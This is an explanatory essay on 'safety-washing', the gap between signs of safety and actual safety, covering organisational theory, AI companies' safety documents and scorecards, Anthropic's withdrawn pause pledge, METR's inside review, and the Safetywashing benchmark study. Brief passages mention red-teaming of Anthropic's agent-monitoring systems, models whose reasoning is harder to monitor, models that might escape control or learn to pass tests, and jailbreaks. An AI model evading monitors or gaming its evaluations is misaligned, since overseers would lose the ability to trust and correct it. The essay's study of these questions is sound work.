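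A hospital will notice at once if the software that sorts its emergency patients crashes, but it probably won't notice if the software ranks heart attacks slightly too low, because some of those patients would have died anyway and others go home and collapse there. The vendor may not find out either. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that doctors often see the effects of their decisions quickly, whereas developers may never see the effects of how they designed and trained an AI system.

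Inspectors of physical work have the same difficulty. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, gives the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even people from the crews' own company have to phone the supervisor to find them, so no visitor sees how they work when they are alone.

The first premise fails wherever buyers can see failures for themselves. A bank that buys fraud-detection software will hear from angry customers about much of the fraud it missed, and will not trust a certificate for long after that. A product's place on the line can also change. According to Meyer and Rowan, American schools once gave rather specific training, which people judged by strict criteria, and later offered a vaguer service, which people judged by certification. Similarly, a vendor that used to promise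 to catch 95% of heart attacks could start promising "responsible triage" instead. Hospitals could make failures easier to see by pooling records of what happened to their patients.

### Why people accept the signs

Meyer and Rowan offer an explanation of why buyers who can't see safety usually accept a sign of it, rather than refusing to buy or demanding better evidence. Modern societies have ready-made ideas of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, because people assume they are rational whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which helps it raise money, and some protection if things go wrong. For example, the owners of a building need No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Managers can commission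 economic analyses that no one reads, then use them after a failure to show that they were prudent. An AI ethics board or a folder of risk assessments could provide the same legitimacy and protection.

General rules often fit particular work badly, and they can conflict with one another. A conventional treatment, for example, may make little sense for a particular patient. Enforcing every rule would obstruct the work, inspecting closely would create a public record of how far the work departs from the rules, and abandoning the rules would lose the organisation the legitimacy they provide. So the organisation keeps its rules and lets its staff do what seems to work, a practice called decoupling. Managers leave decisions to professionals, keep goals vague and collect little information about results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's description, aim to treat patients, which is easier to demonstrate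 than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, partly because inspection implies that somebody may not be acting in good faith.

This explains the survival of an empty procedure better than fraud does. A procedure that no longer serves its original purpose is still useful as proof of respectability. The article is theoretical, though. It sets out six propositions and suggests ways to test them, but tests none.

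Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applied similar reasoning to auditors in a pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), and then a book. British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't easily judge surgery or teaching, so they checked the systems these organisations used to check themselves, and the organisations learned to produce records auditors could follow. Power called the result a ritual of verification, which reassures people even when nobody can say what it has found. When a scandal showed that an audit had missed something, people usually demanded more auditing. Audits of AI management systems come close to Power's description, since the auditor may spend the visit on the vendor's monitoring plan and minutes and never look at how the software ranks a patient.

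Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, objects that Power lumps together very different practices as "audit". This is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI, where "audit" can mean either reading a vendor's policies or running its software on thousands of test cases. Power's account fits the first much better. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, an essay reviewing the book of the same name, had already conceded that many of the book's claims needed more evidence, and that researchers had yet to show that the audit explosion went beyond Britain. Critics also complained that the theory had no mechanism to explain why auditing persists. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a model of the audit trail in which staff who spend years producing records for auditors become disposed to go on producing them.

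Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, found that judges can also accept outward signs of compliance. American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but did not specify what an employer must do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, diversity offices and internal grievance procedures, which they recommended to one another as good protection. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Companies thus helped set the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman and colleagues studied about a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over that period.

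Edelman's work supports the second premise in court, where it seems least likely to hold because a court can compel witnesses and documents that no buyer could get. It also gives reason to worry about American laws that give a legal defence to companies following a recognised AI framework. This is less of a concern in Texas, where a judge must also ask whether the company found the violation and so can't rely only on its adherence to a framework.

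### Safety work and the safety of work

Decoupling can also happen among people whose whole job is safety. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define the "safety of work" as the prevention of injury, and "safety work" as the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety. In the 2020 talk, Rae listed four things that directly affect whether a worker gets hurt: the surroundings, the people nearby, the way the task is done and the tools. Risk assessments, inductions and injury statistics can help only by changing one of these. A written method statement, for instance, can't change what someone does on site if nobody reads it. Provan had come across a 26-page one for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

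Rae gave three reasons why organisations do so much safety work. They want to demonstrate safety to outsiders, such as an inspector who will ask for the form. They want to feel that they care, for example by opening a meeting with a few words about safety, even if they then make decisions that compromise it. And they have a management system that requires documents. Regulators encourage this because they can't watch the work itself, so they check the paperwork. Evidence that safety activities took place then replaces evidence that the work itself is safe, which Rae and Provan consider extremely difficult to obtain.

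*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) provides some field evidence for this account. The safety professionals it studied concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety, and their organisations made it hard for them to work on physical hazards. They often could not say what a task was for, and when their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, those aims took priority. The same division between administrative work and work on hazards applies to AI companies. For the hospital's software, the equivalents of Rae's four things might include the training data, the point at which the software raises an alarm and the number of nurses free to question its rankings. A completed impact assessment protects patients only if it changes one of these.

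Provan and Rae do not dismiss safety work. Rae said some of it makes a big difference, but the trouble is not knowing which. Provan argued that there is no standard for safety, only a point that regulators, companies, experts and the community agree on. That goes too far, at least for physical harm. A patient with an untreated heart attack is in danger whatever these groups agree on, and if safety were only agreement, signs of safety could not drift away from actual safety.

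### When signs are cheap

The third premise is easiest to accept for statements of principle. Mittelstadt writes that signing a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing", and it can immediately improve their reputation. Mittelstadt also supports the fourth premise, noting that developers work under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits. Certificates and audits cost money, though usually less than redesigning a product.

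The third premise, however, is too loose. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that buyers can learn from a sign if careful sellers can obtain it more cheaply than careless ones. How much the sign costs relative to safety matters less. Suppose an outside laboratory runs the patient-sorting software on 10,000 patient records the vendor has never seen, and certifies any product that finds nearly all the heart attacks. The test might be cheap, but a vendor with bad software couldn't pass it at any price. The critics need a narrower premise, that *careless* sellers can get the sign cheaply. This is plausible for a questionnaire that the seller fills in itself, but much less so for the laboratory test.

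Punishment also makes it more expensive to fake a sign of safety. Suppose the paperwork costs a vendor \$30,000 and the safety work it describes costs another \$300,000. A vendor that does only the paperwork saves \$300,000. If *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what exposure would cost in fines and lost sales, cheating pays when *pL* is less than \$300,000. To deter the vendor, the loss would have to exceed \$6 million if the chance of exposure were 1 in 20, but only \$600,000 if it were 1 in 2. Real vendors don't calculate so neatly, and some would do the work anyway because they care about patients. But because deterrence depends on both the chance of exposure and the size of the loss, regulators can get as much from finding more false claims as from raising fines.

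Competition matters less than critics tend to assume. American school districts have a near-monopoly, yet Meyer and Rowan treat schools as a leading case of decoupling. A public hospital that wrote its own software might therefore accumulate empty procedures even without competitors. Competition can even discourage empty procedures once buyers can tell which products fail.

### When a measure becomes a target

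Two "laws" from the 1970s describe how a procedure could lose its purpose over time, as the critics conclude. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana, in the American South, paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the pupils answers to questions on the test. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, made the similar point about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities start to rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a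 good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive at the hospital, 20 of them with heart attacks. The software ranks 950 patients correctly, including 16 of the 20, so its accuracy is 95%. The contract rewards the vendor for accuracy, and the vendor releases an update that ranks 15 more minor injuries correctly but misses 10 more heart attacks. The software now ranks 955 patients correctly, which raises its accuracy to 95.5%, but it catches only 6 heart attacks instead of 16. The engineers may have done this innocently, by keeping whichever version scored better.

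In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. A policy can be decoupled from practice, as when a hospital's rules require nurses to review each ranking and the nurses don't. Means can also be decoupled from ends, as when everyone follows the procedure and it does no good. The vendor with the rising accuracy score is an example of the second kind, which differs somewhat from the gap Meyer and Rowan described because nobody has falsified a record or skipped a step. An auditor can catch nurses who skip their reviews, but the vendor would pass the audit, and checking the same number more strictly would make matters worse.

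Goodhart's law matters less when the measure is very close to the goal and someone other than the party being judged does the measuring. If the contract rewarded the vendor for heart attacks caught, and the hospital counted them from its own records, the vendor's simplest way to score well would be to catch more heart attacks. But the vendor could also raise its score by ranking almost everyone as urgent, so the hospital would have to count false alarms as well.

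### The case for procedures

Defenders of procedures can point to what happens without them. Mittelstadt finds that many AI guidelines contain principles similar to those of medical ethics, but that AI development lacks four things that make such principles effective among doctors. First, doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to do so, while AI developers answer to shareholders and have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first. Second, medicine has a long history in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to stricter rules. Third, its methods for putting principles into practice, including ethics committees and accreditation, have been tested. Fourth, malpractice law and licensing boards can end a doctor's career.

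Terms such as "fairness" have several legitimate but conflicting meanings, so a developer who has only the principle will choose a meaning alone. Mittelstadt therefore asks for largely procedural measures, including documentation, independent audits, binding accountability and perhaps licences for people who build high-risk systems. Critics who say a checklist has emptied a principle of its meaning should consider how little guidance developers got from the principle before the checklist existed. But Mittelstadt's argument does not support selling weak procedures. The article cites research in which codes of conduct affected behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

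Power also opposes auditing less completely than the word "ritual" suggests. On the day the pamphlet appeared, Power wrote in The Independent that society needs audits, often very demanding ones, because the tendencies towards fraud and waste are strong without strict outside oversight. Power objected that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace more local, face-to-face accountability.

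Ceremony may itself do some good. Meyer and Rowan argue that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's official story also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and that this may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are worse for society overall. Rae and Provan add that safety work may be necessary even where it prevents no injuries, because an organisation that could not convince others it was doing enough would be unable to operate. Staying in business is a good reason for a company to do safety work, but it gives patients little reason to trust that work.

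Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that "aspirational talk", in which a company describes itself as more responsible than it is, can stimulate improvement because employees and critics can hold the company to its words. Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", may be an example, though Ben Green, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, counts it among the superficial assurances of its time. When Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, they quoted the motto in their letter, and Google did not renew the contract. It's impossible to know whether they would have won without the motto. Mittelstadt finds some hope in such protests but observes that the protesters often suffer badly for them, and thinks it unacceptable that people affected by AI should have to depend on them. Aspirational talk also works only if someone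 inside or outside the company has the power to hold it to its promise, and the company can always rewrite that promise.

Bietti's warning against "ethics bashing" gives little support to corporate ethics programmes, though people sometimes cite it in their defence. Bietti is defending ethics as a way of reasoning, and doesn't want critics to treat it as a rival to law and justice. Bietti largely agrees with critics of the programmes themselves, allowing some exceptions but concluding that many "largely remain a façade". The criticism extends to programmes that do some good. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts, may make decisions about posts fairer, but it also draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see, which Facebook can still change as it likes. Bietti attributes IBM's 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose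 facial recognition to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not to the company's internal ethics process.

### Three predictions

The critics' argument makes at least three testable predictions that its opponents have reason to doubt. One is that if certificates are checked so weakly that any applicant can get one with paperwork, certified firms should be no safer than others. They could even be less safe, because firms with something to hide gain most from looking respectable. A study of the website privacy seal TRUSTe examined this possibility. People who believe in aspirational talk would expect certified firms to improve after they sign up, even if they start out no better than their competitors. A fair test therefore has to compare firms with one another and follow them over time.

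The critics also expect auditors paid by their clients to report too favourably, because a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. Since a client may deserve a favourable report, researchers have to check for bias by measuring the same thing again independently, as they did in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If professional pride and fear for their reputation keep auditors honest, who pays them should not affect their reports.

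Finally, the gap between the signs of safety and the facts should be widest where harm is hard to see. The hospital vendor's records should be fairly reliable about crashes, which nurses would report anyway, and much less reliable about missed heart attacks. If the records were equally poor on both, understaffing or incompetence would be a likelier explanation than the critics' argument. This prediction is the hardest of the three to test, because harm hidden from buyers is usually hidden from researchers too. Researchers would have to find out what happened to the patients whom the software ranked as minor cases and the hospital sent home.

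## What companies' safety documents say and how far they are kept

Researchers without inside access to an AI company can still read what it publishes. The large developers publish a lot, including principles, policies, test results and, lately, long reports on the risks of their own models. Some researchers study the language of these texts, while others treat the texts as promises and look for signs that the company kept them. In 2026 one group of outsiders got enough access to a company to compare a safety report with the data behind it.

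### How companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results and screened them for relevance. About half the final set were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method for studying how language makes an arrangement seem natural and who it puts in charge.

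De and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spread responsibility widely. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which would be hard to enforce because humanity as a whole can't sue. Google used a prohibited-use policy to tell users how to behave responsibly, and all three companies called on governments to help. But the documents were vague about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. Google advised governments to change liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law fails. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

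De and colleagues conclude that this language makes companies look like diligent stewards while limiting outside control. Some of it may be sincere, since a company can genuinely fear bad rules, and the same documents ask for enforceable rules on transparency. The frequent mentions of responsibility are also to be expected, because the researchers searched for that word. The vagueness about accountability is better evidence, because they searched for that word too and still couldn't find out who would face consequences.

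The companies also compared themselves with older dangerous industries. Anthropic likened its model evaluations to the monitoring of nuclear power and the flight testing of aircraft. These comparisons are reasonable as descriptions of testing, but regulators can close a reactor or ground a plane. Anthropic had no such regulator when De and colleagues finished collecting documents in July 2025.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the OpenAI case study, relied more on counting words. It covered 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. It treated related words such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one concept and tracked each concept by year. Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber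 included the word. In 2024 OpenAI's articles mentioned ethics 7 times and safety 687 times.

A low count for one word is weak evidence of neglect, since engineers can reduce bias in a model without calling it ethics. Totals also grow when a company publishes more. Mentions of safety rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, when OpenAI had far more to write about. A word can also have several meanings. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, almost certainly because OpenAI was writing about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. "Safety" is just as ambiguous because its meaning has widened so much.

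The study's evidence on labels is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI chose the labels itself. The company had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

Both studies can establish what a company claimed, which harms it named and whom it put in charge. Critics can base a charge of safety-washing on those claims, but the documents alone can't show whether the work behind them is any good. OpenAI's documents, for example, mention a committee that makes recommendations on critical safety decisions, but they don't show whether it has ever delayed a release. A developer that writes badly about safety may still have excellent engineers.

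### Scoring companies on their promises

Scorecards are meant to measure companies' conduct more directly. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous weaknesses before release, to report publicly on the models' limits and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies. They broke the commitments into more specific criteria and gave credit for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed.

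OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, and a company with strong defences has some reason not to describe them to thieves. The zeros still show a lack of disclosure, because a company could publish the result of an outside security inspection without revealing much about its defences.

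The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, covers more ground. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F nothing. The reviewers worked from public material and from the companies' answers to a survey. Their overall grades, with those for two of the six areas, were:

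| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F |

"Existential safety" concerns preparations for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. Reviewers called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate".

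One objection to both scorecards is that they measure disclosure more than safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The index's results give the objection some support. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the three leading companies all got their best grades in that area. The evidence for the other five areas also comes largely from what companies chose to publish or tell the institute, so a company could raise its grade by describing its practices better.

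The objection has limits, though. The reviewers did not simply reward companies for publishing documents, since they gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, a subject on which it publishes constantly. Disclosure also has some value of its own, because it gives outsiders claims to check, and a false claim may lead to a lawsuit. But Martino Lena points out that companies largely decide what is relevant enough to disclose, so a developer can meet a disclosure requirement while revealing little. Fuller disclosure may still reveal something worrying. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. A scorecard could fairly credit OpenAI for the disclosure and still mark it down for the release.

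A change of grade is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions could reflect worse conduct, stricter reviewers or better evidence. The index is more reliable when it records that a company has withdrawn a promise, since anyone can compare the old text with the new one. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this meant that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

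### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the best known of these pledges. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, the company promised to pause training until the safeguards caught up.

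Anthropic's policy was much closer to a control than most published principles, because it named a condition and an action and could have cost the company a great deal of money. Other developers wrote similar policies. By February 2025, METR, a non-profit evaluator, listed eight companies with published ones, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had promoted the idea from the start, and it explained why it found such policies promising in the same month that Anthropic published its own. That early support is relevant to METR's later reviews of Anthropic.

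In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could hardly meet some of the requirements for the most dangerous models. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

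The argument about competitors is serious and may be right, but it was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having competitors. A pledge to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, which is usually when rivals are close behind. If close rivals are a good reason to drop the pledge, it offered much less protection than it appeared to. The other reasons are more convincing as lessons from experience, since Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a line.

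Whether this was safety-washing depends on the period. After February 2026 nobody could reasonably rely on the old pledge, because Anthropic had publicly withdrawn it. Before then, people who joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulation partly because of the pledge were relying on something Anthropic could remove by editing a document. There is no good evidence that Anthropic made the pledge in bad faith. But if safety-washing is defined by the impression a claim gives, sincerity in 2023 would make the fault less serious without removing it.

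In November, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pledge. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

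The list of names is evidence of little beyond distrust, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they would presumably disagree about what a safe AI company should do. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also signed. His signing is compatible with the institute's index from four months earlier, which ranked Anthropic first of nine companies but gave it a C+.

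The accusation of racing is easier to test. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI world to slow the pace at which it improves its models. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported both facts for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is awkward for the company, but most of the year METR measured came before the essay, so the estimate can't show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's advice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with their models. If so, Anthropic did slow down somewhat without having pledged to, but outsiders learned of this from Anthropic.

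### Checking a report from the inside

Outsiders began to test some of Anthropic's claims before the company changed its policy. METR reviewed a trial version of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, and in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities. Reading Anthropic's publications could not have revealed them, because even a good description of the monitoring would not show whether it worked.

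Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the survey had too small a sample, coarse questions and a framing that could skew the answers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been the only evidence, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

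Anthropic was apparently right about the risk, but its report gave readers poor grounds for believing it. Anthropic would probably have earned credit on a scorecard for publishing the report, and an observer who waited for a catastrophe would have noticed nothing wrong. Only a reader with technical knowledge and some non-public material could see the weakness in the report's support for its conclusion. This matters because a company that reaches a correct conclusion from a bad survey may use the same survey next time, when the model is more dangerous.

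*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though its control over such reviews has since changed. They report that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but reviewers who know that the client holds a veto may write more gently.

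On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. A METR team received "employee-like access", which Neely says meant company hardware, office space and internal tools for six people. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Neely notes that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

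The terms also address financial conflicts of interest, at least in part. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations, so it has no fee to lose by criticising a developer. But developers give it free use of their models, and it depends on them for access, which donors could not replace.

#### What METR found

METR published two reports on 5 November after eleven weeks of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team did not try the unreleased models themselves.

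One report estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on roughly twice the old rate for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the increase. These figures don't measure harm, but faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix what is wrong with each model.

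The other report compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the unpublished version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

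The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's scaling policy has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, so it mattered a good deal whether readers thought the company had crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and whose reading was that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra did not present this as METR's finding.

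Anthropic's August sentence was defensible word for word, but it sounded firmer than the company's own analysis because the public version left out the doubt. Five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The filing doesn't show whether METR's work prompted the change, but without that work investors would at least have had much less reason to question the August wording.

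#### What readers still could not check

The public saw METR's conclusions, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers go faster. METR wrote at the top of both reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October announcement. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

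Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make AI less safe if that research is already accelerating dangerously. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR was at least free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

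Readers therefore rely somewhat less on Anthropic's word and more on METR's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models and has now contradicted the company in print. But the public can't repeat METR's analysis, and the METR team itself was not unanimous. Cotra has argued that the field has a deeper problem, which is that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests. An evaluator working inside a company can find out whether it has reported its data fairly, but still not know whether those are the right data for assessing the risk.

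Outside evaluators' access also still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although METR got more access than it had expected. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving Britain's AI Security Institute access beforehand, only days before Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which could make such access a legal duty.

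## Whether safety benchmark scores measure safety

Few outsiders get inside an AI company, so most people judge a model by the scores its developer publishes. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested it. Many of the card's scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some benchmarks measure abilities such as mathematics, while others are presented as tests of safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

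Richard Ren and colleagues tested how different the two kinds are in a 2024 paper titled *Safetywashing*, like Scholl's post. They concluded that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

### How the study worked

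The main analysis covered 26 chat models (language models trained to follow instructions). The researchers gathered each model's scores on twelve ability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's twelve scores into one number.

Principal component analysis is easiest to picture with two tests. On a chart with mathematics scores along the bottom and reading scores up the side, each model is a dot. Models that are good at one are mostly good at the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its capability score. The calculation is the same with twelve tests. In the study, the line accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' ability scores, so one number captured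 most of the differences in their scores.

Next, the researchers calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

Suppose a hospital is choosing one of five chatbots to answer patients' questions. It has their capability scores and results on two safety tests. One is a quiz on medical myths, and the other measures how often a chatbot resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

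| Chatbot | Capability score | Medical myths quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | −3 | 41% | 60% |
| Birch | −1 | 55% | 52% |
| Cedar | 0 | 68% | 81% |
| Dogwood | 1 | 63% | 47% |
| Elm | 3 | 80% | 70% |

The correlation depends on *d*, the difference between each chatbot's rank on capability and its rank on the safety test. For *n* chatbots, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. The chatbots rank in the same order on the quiz as on capability, except that Cedar and Dogwood swap places. The squared differences therefore add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For jailbreaks they add up to 18, and the correlation is only 10%.

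The capability scores predict the quiz results almost perfectly. If Elm's maker advertises its 80% as a safety achievement, the hospital can't tell whether the maker did anything except build a more capable chatbot. Elm still repeats fewer medical myths than Ash, and patients benefit from that whatever the cause. The jailbreak results are more informative, because Dogwood is more capable than Cedar but much easier to misuse.

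A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If the quiz scores ran only from 79% to 80%, the correlation could still be 90%, but so small a difference would be of little use in advertising. The commenter nostalgebraist raised this issue on LessWrong under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper. One of the paper's authors, adamk, largely agreed.

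### What tracked ability and what did not

The results below are for chat models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
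| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
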